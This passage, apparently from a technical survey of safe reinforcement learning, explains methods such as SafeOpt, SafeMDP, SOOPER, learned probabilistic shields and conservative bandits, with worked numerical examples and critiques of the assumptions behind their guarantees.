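Dyna-SAuR's failure count excludes the collection of its initial data, which consist of 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. Eisele and colleagues collected these data with a stabilising controller, but added noise to its actions and replaced every second action with a random one. They do not report how often the pole or the walker fell during this stage, although on a real machine someone would have to repair the damage from those falls too.

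## Optimistic exploration inside a certified region that grows

Dyna-SAuR's filter allows more actions as its data improve. In an older line of work, the permitted region grows by an explicit rule with proven guarantees. These algorithms use pessimistic assumptions to determine which actions the learner may take and optimistic ones to choose among them. Each observation rules out some models in the confidence set, and once the models that predict the worst outcomes are ruled out, the monitor can permit more actions.

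### A cart that learns its own brakes

Suppose the cart's engineers no longer know exactly how hard it can brake, only that the figure is between 1.25 and 2.75 m/s². The monitor has to use the lower figure, so at 4 m/s it requires 16/(2 × 1.25) = 6.4 m to the wall. With the best brakes in the range, 2.9 m would be enough. Positions between 2.9 and 6.4 m from the wall may or may not be safe at that speed.

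If the best rewards at that speed are 4.5 m from the wall, an optimistic learner treats the spot as possibly reachable and collects data to find out whether it is. It drives where the monitor already permits, brakes hard and measures the deceleration. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so narrowing the range from 2 ± 0.75 to 2 ± 0.2 m/s² takes about 14 times as many measurements. The lower end is then 1.8 m/s², the required distance falls to about 4.4 m, and the learner may drive to the spot. A further 16-fold increase in data would narrow the range to 2 ± 0.05 m/s² and shorten the required distance by only another 34 cm.

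The cart's problem is easy because one number describes its brakes everywhere. It can test them 50 m from the wall, where testing is safe, and the result still holds at 4.5 m. On a floor with dusty patches, a test in one place tells the cart less about another, so safe exploration depends on how far from the test site a safe result still applies.

### SafeOpt, one trial at a time

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, based their SafeOpt algorithm on an assumption about this. The agent picks a setting x from a finite list and observes a noisy measurement of its value f(x). It must never try a setting whose value is below a threshold h. One of their test problems is electrical stimulation of the injured spinal cord, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful. No state carries over from one trial to the next, so any setting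 can follow any other.

SafeOpt starts from a seed set of at least one setting already known to be safe. It also needs a smoothness constant L, which is the most f can change per unit of distance between settings, and a bound on how complicated f is. From that bound and the data, a Gaussian process gives each setting x an interval from ℓ(x) to u(x) that contains f(x) with high probability.

Take eleven settings in a row, with a threshold of 0, L = 1 per step, and setting 0 as the seed. The agent does not know the true values:

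| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Each round begins with certification. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some certified setting x satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h

After a few trials of setting 0, its interval might run from 1.7 to 2.3. That certifies setting 1, because 1.7 − 1 is above zero, but not setting 2.

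SafeOpt then looks for expanders, which are certified settings that could let it certify a new setting if their true value were at the top of their interval. It tests for them with the same inequality, using u(x) in place of ℓ(x). Setting 0 passes because 2.3 − 2 is above zero, so more trials there might let SafeOpt certify setting 2.

SafeOpt also looks for maximisers, the certified settings that could still be the best. A certified setting is a maximiser if the upper end of its interval is at least as high as the highest lower end among all certified settings. SafeOpt has not tried setting 1 yet, so that setting's interval might run from 0.8 to 3.2, which would make it both a maximiser and an expander.

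SafeOpt tries the expander or maximiser with the widest interval, which here is setting 1. A few trials narrow that interval to between 2.3 and 2.9, which certifies settings 2 and 3. Setting 3 later certifies settings 4 and 5. The certified region then stops growing because no setting in it has a value high enough, given its distance from setting 6, to certify setting 6. SafeOpt finally recommends setting 2, which has a value of 3.0.

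*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains, for a related method, why both kinds of candidate are necessary. A method that only tries to expand the region keeps sampling near the border until the region can grow no further, while one that only searches for the best value stops expanding once the border no longer looks promising. Sui and colleagues observed the second failure in tests on 100 random functions. A simpler algorithm that always tried the certified setting with the highest upper end sometimes got stuck because it neglected poor settings at the border that would have led to better ones. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value.

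Their theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, both that SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and that after a finite number of trials it can name a setting within ε of the best one in the reachable set. This set contains every setting that repeated certification could reach from the seed if the agent knew each value to within ε. The bound on the number of trials grows with the size of the reachable set and at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples it. The proof assumes that the seed is safe, that L and the complexity bound are correct, and that the measurement noise is bounded and averages zero.

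Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded film ratings and on recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries. SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe choices, while an ordinary optimistic algorithm soon made one.

### What the seed cannot reach

Setting 10 is safe and worth more than setting 2, but SafeOpt will never try it. Certification spreads from each setting to its neighbours, and setting 6 stops it from reaching setting 10. More trials don't help, because the obstacle is setting 6's true value, not uncertainty about it. Sui and colleagues note that no algorithm limited to the same kind of knowledge could certify anything outside the reachable set. They therefore measure SafeOpt against the best reachable setting, which can be much worse than the best safe one. A second seed at setting 9 would solve the problem here, but someone would have to supply it.

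The smoothness constant has as much influence as the seed. With L = 2 instead of 1, the certified region stops growing at setting 4, so the agent never certifies setting 5, although it is safe. With L = 3, the agent cannot certify even the seed's nearest neighbour. Too low a constant is worse because it can lead the agent to certify unsafe settings. With L = 0.5, the agent uses the value of setting 2 to certify everything up to six steps away, including setting 6, which is unsafe.

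Engineers rarely know L. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) certifies a controller setting without it, by checking that the lower end of the setting's own interval is above the threshold. Certification then relies instead on the Gaussian process, whose intervals depend on an assumption about how similar neighbouring values are.

A larger seed set can also help. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) includes a problem whose best action lies outside the sets that two SafeOpt-type algorithms can reach. The paper's own algorithm, which first samples the seed set at random and then searches optimistically, outperformed both once the seed set contained enough actions.

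### Getting there and back

A robot has to travel from one setting to another rather than jump, so it can't use a safe place if every route there is dangerous, and it will get stuck there if there is no route back.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. If someone recalls the agent at a random moment, there must be a policy that brings it home with at least a chosen probability. The paper gives the example of a novice who flies a model helicopter low enough to land it safely by shutting it down.

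The same return policy has to work in every plausible environment, because the agent doesn't know which one is real. If the way back is on the left in one and on the right in another, the agent knows that a way back exists but not which direction to take.

Averaging over the environments doesn't work either. For example, a robot's only way home might be a door that is either always open or always locked, with a 50% probability of each. In the average model, each push has a 50% chance of opening the door, so ten pushes would almost certainly succeed. In reality, if the first push fails, all the others will too.

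Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. They therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check, which uses the average model and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about each transition. For the door, the penalty reduces the estimated chance of getting home to zero, although the real chance is 50%. The method errs on the side of caution, so it can forbid safe exploration. Sui and colleagues also point out that it has no convergence guarantee.

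*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combined the return requirement with SafeOpt's certification. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, requires a model of where each action leads, but not of which states are safe. It admits a new state only if the state passes the smoothness test, the agent can step to it from the region already admitted, and a path of certified states leads back. The agent then takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain expander and measures there.

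With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and finds the entire region that meets these conditions, up to accuracy ε. Besides SafeOpt's assumptions, the theorem requires deterministic movement and a seed region in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation on a real elevation map of a 120 by 70 m area of Mars, divided into 1 m squares. The rover can't climb slopes steeper than 30°, and the experiment used a limit of 25° to leave a margin. Driving downhill is always allowed, so the rover could enter a crater on the map and never get out. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements and stayed out of the crater.

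Each condition mattered. Without the return requirement, the rover soon got stuck. Without the slope limit, it drove into the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. Without the rule that favours expanders, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

The theorem does not cover this run, however. Turchetta and colleagues used intervals of about 1.4 standard deviations on each side, which they intended to make each step safe rather than the whole journey. The theorem's formula requires intervals so wide that a rover would hardly leave its seed. At the 100th measurement, with a failure probability of 5%, they extend more than 360 standard deviations on each side, even if the term for how much the data can reveal is as low as 1.

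### Asking only about what the task needs

SafeOpt and SafeMDP explore the whole reachable region, including parts irrelevant to the task. In the example with eleven settings, SafeOpt may test settings 4 and 5 to find out whether 6 is safe, even when the data already show that 2 is better than either. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls this kind of expansion "undirected".

In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) proposed a remedy called GoOSE. It keeps a pessimistic set of decisions certified as safe and a larger optimistic set of decisions that might still turn out to be safe. An ordinary optimiser that does not account for safety proposes a decision from the optimistic set. If that decision is certified, the agent tries it.

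If the optimiser's proposal isn't in the certified set, GoOSE runs trials inside the set that help show whether the proposal is safe, rather than just overriding it. It continues until it can certify the proposal or exclude it from the optimistic set, and then the optimiser proposes again. In the worst case GoOSE still has to explore everything, but in the tests it needed far fewer trials than the earlier methods.

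These algorithms keep a list of every decision or state, which is impractical for a robot with many continuous variables. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list with a learned probabilistic model of the dynamics. It plans optimistically where the model is uncertain, but pessimistically about the safety constraints. It tries motions it cannot yet predict, so it wastes few trials on those it can. Under regularity assumptions, ActSafe provably stays safe during learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. A practical version learns from camera images.

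Unlike GoOSE, ActSafe does not direct its trials towards the task. Wendl and colleagues, three of whom also wrote ActSafe, observe that it ignores reward while it expands the region, so it may perform poorly until that phase ends. The theorem guarantees a good policy only at the end.

### SOOPER's budget

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, starts with a fallback, which is a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data, and a budget d for the expected discounted cost of an episode. Before each step, a monitor checks whether the expected cost would stay within the budget if the learner took its action and the fallback then took over. The algorithm has no separate expansion phase and no explicit set of safe states.

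To be safe, the monitor would have to find the worst cost that any model in the confidence set predicts, but that search is too slow. SOOPER instead simulates the model's best guess and adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) ], with action a first and the fallback afterwards

Here σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state. Wendl and colleagues prove that if λ is large enough, Q is at least as high as the worst-case cost. The monitor accepts the action at step t if

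cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

Otherwise, the fallback takes over and drives until the end of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10 and costs are not discounted. A car has already incurred a cost of 3 when the learner proposes a short cut between two obstacles. The model predicts a cost of 2 for the short cut and the fallback's drive after it, and the uncertainty charge adds 6. The total of 11 exceeds the budget, so the fallback takes over. Some episodes later, better data have halved the charge to 3. The total is now 8, so the monitor allows the short cut.

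The safety argument resembles the one for the braking cart. Each accepted action leaves enough of the budget, in expectation, for the fallback to finish the episode. The monitor's decision depends on the cost so far as well as the state, so it may accept a shortcut when little cost has accumulated and reject the same shortcut when much of the budget is gone.

### Practising in a model that stops at the fallback

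The learner trains in simulation, on the learned model, where it can safely break any rule. SOOPER changes the simulation only by ending the episode when an action would trigger the fallback, and giving the learner a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would have earned from there.

If the fallback would earn at least 40, a route that earns 20 before triggering it scores 60. A route that earns 75 without triggering the fallback scores more, so the learner comes to prefer that route. If no such route exists, the learner loses nothing by relying on the fallback. SAILR also ends the episode at an intervention, but engineers have to choose the final reward by hand.

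Ending the episode also turns a problem with a cost constraint into an unconstrained one that standard learning algorithms can solve. When Wendl and colleagues removed this termination, the learner had no signal that it was triggering the fallback, and it kept incurring high costs in two simulated tasks.

The last ingredient is a bonus for uncertainty. The learner maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand) · ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) ]

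The two weights reflect two reasons for visiting poorly known states. These states may offer more reward, and data from them reduce the uncertainty penalty in Q, so the monitor can permit more actions later. The same quantity σ therefore raises both the learner's estimate of an action's value and the monitor's estimate of its cost.

In tests on a simulated cart that swings up a pole, regret was lowest with a bonus of intermediate size. A bonus that was too small left the permitted region too small, and one that was too large wasted episodes on exploration.

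### The two theorems and their price

Both of SOOPER's theorems rest on the same assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Noise | Independent Gaussian disturbances with zero mean and constant variance, added to the next state |
| Smoothness | Limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost change, with known constants |
| Regularity | A known bound on the complexity of the dynamics, and a bounded kernel (the function that describes how similar two situations are) |
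| Calibration | A confidence set that contains the true dynamics in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Fallback: budget | A fallback that meets the budget under every model in the initial confidence set |
| Fallback: cost | From every state, an expected cost no higher than that of the best safe policy, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Fallback: form | Gaussian randomness in its actions, truncated to the permitted range |

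The main proofs also treat the reward and cost functions as known, and an appendix sketches the extension to learned ones.

Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. Theorem 2 concerns regret, measured against the best policy that meets the budget. It adds two assumptions: that this policy stays strictly below the budget, and that the probability density of its actions has an upper limit. The total regret over N episodes then grows no faster than

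Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much information about the dynamics the agent could gather in about N log N steps. If Γ stayed constant, 100 times as many episodes would bring only 10 times as much total regret, so the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth. Unlike ActSafe's guarantee, this one covers performance throughout learning.

However, the bound is useful only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N, which holds for very smooth dynamics but not for rough ones. The constant can also be enormous because it contains the factor exp(D²/(2σₐ²)), where D is the width of the action range and σₐ is the spread of the fallback's random actions. For a single action between −1 and 1, this factor is about 3,000 with a spread of 0.5 and about 5 × 10²¹ with a spread of 0.2. The theorem shows that SOOPER eventually learns, but it does not predict how many episodes that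 takes. It also does not cover a deterministic fallback, such as one that always brakes the same way.

The requirement on the fallback's cost is also demanding, because the fallback must incur no more cost than the best safe policy from every state, including states it would never visit by itself. Wendl and colleagues explain that otherwise SOOPER converges to the best policy among those from which the fallback can always take over within the budget. The fallback thus limits SOOPER in the same way that the seed limits SafeOpt.

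Both theorems guarantee only the expected cost of an episode, so a rare, high-cost crash can still fit within the budget. The guarantee also requires someone or something to reset the machine to a starting state after each episode. Wendl and colleagues list both limits as open problems.

### Five simulated tasks and a race car

The practical version of SOOPER estimates uncertainty from disagreement among several neural networks, so nobody has proved that its confidence sets contain the true dynamics. The experiments therefore matter more than the theorems for judging whether this version works.

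In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback on altered dynamics, such as a different pole length or friction, and then let SOOPER learn on the unaltered ones. It was the only method that stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks throughout training. On each task, it earned at least about as much reward as any competitor that also met the limit. The costs were averaged over 128 runs, which fits the theorem, but individual runs can exceed the limit even when the average does not. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when the researchers added random noise of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, a disturbance that the theorem's noise assumption does not cover.

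Another test shows that a fallback can speed up learning as well as prevent accidents. A simulated robot had to find a target half the size of the one used to train SOOPER's fallback. SOOPER learned faster than SAILR, whose fallback only braked, although both started from the same trained policy and stayed within the limit. Two learners that started from scratch had not found a good policy after 200 episodes.

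The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. With a fallback from a simulator, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning over five repetitions and ended with roughly twice the reward of its starting policy. With a fallback from about ten minutes of recorded driving, it also improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit. Hitting a tyre added a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted much less towards the limit than a fast collision, and the car could touch a tyre and still stay within the limit.

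## Shields whose model is estimated during learning

The shield that let the robot onto its ramp used the 10% chance that the wheels slip when the robot retreats. Engineers rarely know such a probability before the robot starts work, but they often know which outcomes are possible, for example that a robot retreating from the ramp either reaches the hall or slides to the landing. A shield can start with these outcomes and estimate their probabilities as the robot learns.

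### From counts to intervals

The simplest estimate of an outcome's probability is the share of trials that had that outcome, but luck can distort it. Suppose an action has a 25% chance of disaster, the limit is 20%, and the agent has tried the action 20 times, with a reset after each disaster. There is a 41% chance that it has seen four disasters or fewer, in which case the estimate is within the limit and the shield allows the action. If there are ten such actions, the shield will almost certainly allow at least one of them, and the learner will keep choosing it if its reward is high.

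An interval makes room for bad luck. If k of N independent trials had a certain outcome, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true value, gives the interval

k/N ± w, with w = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

The interval k/N ± w contains the true probability with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. Suppose an action ended in disaster in 37 of 185 trials, and δ is 5%. Then k/N is 20%, ln(2/δ) is 3.69, and w is √(3.69/370), or about 10 percentage points. With at least 95% confidence, the chance of disaster is between 10% and 30%.

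A shield needs all its intervals to be right at once. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) divides δ equally among all the uncertain transitions, so the chance that any interval is wrong is still at most δ. With 10,000 uncertain transitions, this raises the number of trials needed for an interval of the same width from 185 to only 645, but the agent needs that many for every uncertain action in every state.

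Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound for rare events. After 100 trials without a disaster, its upper bound on the risk is still 13.6%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the counts, lowers that bound to 3.6%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses this interval.

No number of trials can prove that an outcome is impossible, so when engineers don't know the possible outcomes in advance, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that each one has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 5%, then 72 retreats from the hall that all end at the dock are enough to rule out any other outcome with 95% confidence.

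### The worst case and the best case

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a shield can use an interval estimate of an action's risk. Suppose an action's chance of disaster is estimated at 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes 10% and allows it.

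When danger lies several steps ahead, the robust shield chooses the worst probabilities at every step:

risk(s, a) = max over P in the intervals of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s′) is again the lowest achievable risk from the next state, but under the worst probabilities. The optimistic shield takes the minimum over P instead.

Suppose the robot near the stairs has retreated 100 times from the ramp and 100 times from the landing, slipping ten times in each place. With four uncertain transitions and an overall δ of 5%, the interval for the probability of a slip runs from almost 0 to 26%. In the worst case, stepping onto the ramp carries an 8.3% risk of a fall, so a robust shield with a 5% risk limit keeps the robot off it. In the best case, even the landing is almost free of risk, so an optimistic shield lets the robot go there. If the wheels really slip 10% of the time, the true risks are 1.1%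 for the ramp and 11% for the landing, so both shields are wrong.

More data would correct both shields. If slips stay at 10%, the robust shield opens the ramp after about 230 retreats from each place, while the optimistic shield closes the landing only after about 930. But every slip on the landing is a fall down the stairs, so collecting those data would involve about 23 falls with the robust shield and 93 with the optimistic one.

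Galesloot and colleagues avoid this by building a robust shield from a fixed record of past behaviour. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield allows leaves the agent able to stay within the limit from that state on. In simulated tests, the shield helped most when data were scarce. On a Pacman maze, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it. On a frozen lake with holes, policies learned from small records avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

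### A shield that is sound and optimal

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend their earlier risk-budget shield, which avoids Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem, to unknown transition probabilities. The agent still divides its permitted risk among the possible next states, but the average of the new budgets must now stay within the old budget even under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

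Suppose the agent has a budget of 20% and can choose between a harmless action and the one with a 10% to 30% chance of disaster. In the worst case of 30%, it can take the risky action two thirds of the time, since two thirds of 30% is 20%. When further data lower the upper end to 25%, it can take the risky action 80% of the time.

They prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it allows stays within the limit whatever the true probabilities within the intervals are. They also prove that it is optimal, meaning that for any policy that is safe in this sense, the shield allows one that earns at least as much, up to a small error.

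A policy that is safe in reality, but not under the worst probabilities in the intervals, may still be out of reach. The proof bounds this loss too. Let B be the largest total reward or penalty a run can bring, e the largest error in the learned probabilities, and H the longest expected time until a run is either unsafe or safe for good. Let m be the margin by which some policy beats the limit even in the worst case. If the computer finds the risks exactly, the loss is at most

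2B · eH / (m + eH)

With an error of 1%, a time of 100 steps and a margin of 10 percentage points, the bound is 1.8B. That is almost useless, since no policy can lose more than 2B. With an error of 0.01%, the bound falls to 0.18B.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The robust shields met the safety limit wherever they could be computed, and with more samples their rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit, as on the slippery version of Pacman.

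Shields built on point estimates often earned good rewards but frequently exceeded the risk limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The measured safety rates are rough because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and each setting had only three runs. In ordinary Pacman, where the limit is 5%, a policy with exactly that risk has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation. For the robust shields, the theorem is therefore better evidence of safety than the measured rates.

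### How a cautious shield runs out of data

All those samples came from a simulator. At the upper end of the range, covering just one action in each of Pacman's 4,624 safety-relevant states would take 92 million samples. A robot that learns on real hardware gets data only about the actions it takes, and the shield limits which actions it can take.

The robust shield keeps the robot off the ramp because the interval for a slip is too wide. The robot therefore never retreats from the ramp, so the interval never narrows and the shield never changes. Brorholt and colleagues observed such failures in practice and attribute them to the shield treating an action with hardly any record the same as one with a bad record.

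SafeOpt could expand its safe set because it assumed that neighbouring settings have similar values. An interval model estimates each action in each state separately, so 1,000 safe retreats from the hall give it no information about the ramp. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) notes that even methods that generalise can't safely discover policies disconnected from the known ones.

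In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) had avoided this problem by exploring optimistically and using the worst case only to compute the final policy. That works if accidents during learning don't matter.

### Learning the shield and the policy together

Brorholt and colleagues wanted few accidents during learning as well. Their algorithm starts with no data and normally updates its intervals and shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action passes, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. Before the first update, all actions can look equally unsafe, in which case the shield blocks none of them.

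To escape the trap, the agent ignores the shield 5% of the time and picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones.

The default intervals come from Suilen and colleagues. They start wide and then narrow as trials accumulate, with the starting guess counted as a few trials. If the guess runs from almost 0 to almost 1 and counts as ten trials, 37 disasters in 185 trials give an interval of 19% to 24%, compared with 10% to 30% from Hoeffding's inequality. The shield can therefore relax its restrictions much sooner, but the interval has no statistical guarantee. Its width shrinks roughly as one over the number of trials, while sampling error shrinks only as one over the square root of that number, so after many trials the interval can easily miss the true value.

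Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations in five simulated environments, repeating each run 100 times. In the first environment, an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random. In the second, an ant must get past a predator without slipping towards it. In the other three, an agent looks for goals among sinkholes, chooses between a safe road and a dangerous one with a higher reward, or visits checkpoints near a gravity well.

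In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. In the gravity well environment, not knowing these probabilities lowered the reward. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, despite a penalty for crashing. The fully informed shield cut this to 4.5%, with an average reward of 19.9. The adaptive shield cut it to about 4%, but with a reward of only 8.3.

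Robust shields were not always safer. In the aircraft task, the default robust shield produced policies unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above its 5% limit. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first found an imperfect route and gathered data on it. For example, that route's estimated risk might range from 6% to 10%, while a barely tested route with a true risk of 2% might have an estimated range of 0% to 40%. Neither meets the 5% limit in the worst case, so a robust shield picks the route with the lower worst-case risk, 10% rather than 40%, and keeps the agent on it. An optimistic shield lets the agent try the other route and learn that it is safer.

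Point estimates can be too cautious as well. The version in these tests mixed the counts with a prior that treats all outcomes as equally likely. For an action with two outcomes, one of them disastrous, the estimated chance of disaster starts at 50% and is still 7.6% after 100 trials without one. In the ant's world, an agent with this shield hardly left its starting area.

Exploring outside the shield helped for the ant and at the gravity well, where agents restricted to permitted actions missed better routes. In some other environments it made no significant difference, because the first route was good enough. But when agents explore this way, the shield no longer limits the risk during training. An agent that ignores the shield 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. If the robot ignores the shield while on the landing, it has an even chance of choosing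 to walk down the stairs. Brorholt and colleagues suggest directing these random steps towards poorly known states and actions, which would collect more information for the same number of unshielded steps.

Frequent updates did not reliably help either. With an update every 250 episodes, the ant's average reward was −10.7 and 9.7% of its final episodes were unsafe, compared with 6.2 and 3.7% with an update every 1,500. An early shield may commit the agent to a poor route based on very little data. In the sinkhole world, however, the agent earned the most reward with updates every 500 episodes, so no single interval was best across environments.

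### Looking far enough ahead

The number of steps over which the shield counts risk mattered most on the crossroads and at the gravity well. The table gives the average reward of the final policy and the share of episodes in which it was unsafe.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57; 40.1% | 24.61; 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57; 40.1% | 13.55; 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12; 0.0% | 8.27; 4.0% |
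| 200 | 5.12; 0.0% | 1.24; 1.5% |

At the crossroads, the agent chooses a road and must then follow it for 100 steps, so the shield has to account for the danger of the whole road when the agent chooses. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and the shield had no benefit.

A short horizon makes this shield less cautious, because the shield only requires that accidents be unlikely within the horizon, and this requirement does not cover later ones. A short horizon has the opposite effect on a backup filter.

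### Growing a safe set and certifying it

Repeated updates also cause a statistical problem, because a 95% confidence level applies to a set of states chosen before anyone looks at the data. Suppose a search considers 100 candidate sets, all of them unsafe, and a test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each one. If the errors are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one set passes, and the search keeps it because of misleading data. A test on new data would have only a 5% chance of passing that set.

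Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, therefore use separate data for growing a safe set and certifying it. From every state in the set, some policy must keep the system inside for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The growing stage starts with every state that isn't unsafe and repeatedly removes those for which the data can't establish that such a policy exists, until no more states drop out. The resulting candidate set can grow from one round to the next as data accumulate.

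The certifying stage runs the same calculation once, on new data, with the candidate held fixed. If any state drops out, the agent keeps its old shield. At 95% confidence, an unsafe candidate passes at most 5% of the time. The share of accepted sets that are safe can still be below 95%, since every accepted set would be unsafe if the growing stage produced only unsafe candidates.

The new data must be independent of the old. Hashimoto and colleagues require fresh starts and a fixed policy for collecting them, because data from the learner's current policy would depend on the growing stage. Each certification also needs its own batch of data. The risk of a wrong acceptance still adds up across updates, so keeping the total below 5% over 20 updates means testing each one at 99.75% confidence.

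The practice of choosing a candidate on one part of the data and testing it on the rest is older than its use in shields. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) traces it to the Seldonian algorithms of 2019, which can also return "No Solution Found". Using only half the data makes a Hoeffding interval 41% wider. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which applies a similar split to a different problem, notes that held-out selection helps only if the bias it removes outweighs the loss from smaller samples. *SNPL* (2025) instead learns and evaluates policies on the same data, using bounds that hold for a whole set of policies at once.

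Hashimoto and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They ran two learning algorithms 30 times each with the shield and 30 times each without it. With the shield, the number of runs without violations rose from 9 to 30 for both algorithms. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for the other, which could be chance.

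Thirty runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 10%. The car's motion has no randomness beyond its starting position, so the runs barely test how the method handles uncertain outcomes. The researchers also tuned the width of the confidence bounds by hand, so the theorem's confidence level does not apply to these results.

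## What safety costs in regret

In the gravity well environment, agents whose shield had to learn the probabilities received less reward than agents whose shield knew them. Better data could reduce this gap. But no amount of data would let a safe agent match an unrestricted one, because safety requires giving up some behaviour that yields high reward.

Suppose the best policy overall earns a reward of 10 per episode, the best safe policy earns 8, and a learner loses a total of 100√T over T episodes while it finds out what is safe and what earns reward. The loss from learning is 10,000 over 10,000 episodes, or 1 per episode, and 100,000 over a million episodes, or 0.1 per episode. The gap between the two policies stays at 2 per episode however long the agent learns.

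Most regret theorems for safe learners, including SOOPER's, define regret relative to the best safe policy, so they bound the reward lost while learning but leave out the reward permanently lost to the safety constraints. This can make a strict design look better than it is. For example, a cart that is only allowed to stay parked has zero regret.

### An allowance that the fallback earns

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied a problem that has no permanent gap. A company would like to test new versions of its web page, but it can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. This is a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among actions (called arms) in which no state carries over from one round to the next. The current page is the fallback, with a known average reward μ₀, and there are K alternatives. After every round t, the expected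 total reward must satisfy

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

with α = 0.1 for this company. The best arm earns at least μ₀ per round, so it always meets the condition. Wu and colleagues could therefore measure regret against the best arm of all.

If μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, the company has to average 0.45 per round. Each round with the fallback earns αμ₀ = 0.05 more than that, and the surplus goes into an allowance. A round with an arm worth 0.4 takes 0.05 from the allowance, and a round with an arm worth 0.6 adds 0.15. An arm that the learner has never tried might be worth nothing, so its first trial could use up 0.45. The learner therefore has to play the fallback nine times before it can try such an arm.

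Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the arm whose interval has the highest upper end, like any optimistic learner. It then calculates the allowance that would remain if every arm were worth only the lower end of its interval. If that allowance is zero or more, it plays the arm it picked. Otherwise, it plays the fallback.

The number of fallback rounds stays small because exploration can use only a limited amount of the safety allowance. If an arm falls short of the best one by Δ, an optimistic learner drops it after about 4L/Δ² trials, where L grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Each trial uses at most Δ of the allowance, so the arm uses about 4L/Δ in total, or up to 6L/Δ once the proof accounts for errors in the estimates. Each fallback round restores αμ₀. The 6L/Δ bound is large when Δ is small, but in that case either the arm is better than the fallback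 and uses little of the allowance, or the fallback is itself close to the best arm and loses little reward.

Over T rounds, the regret is therefore at most of the order of

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀)

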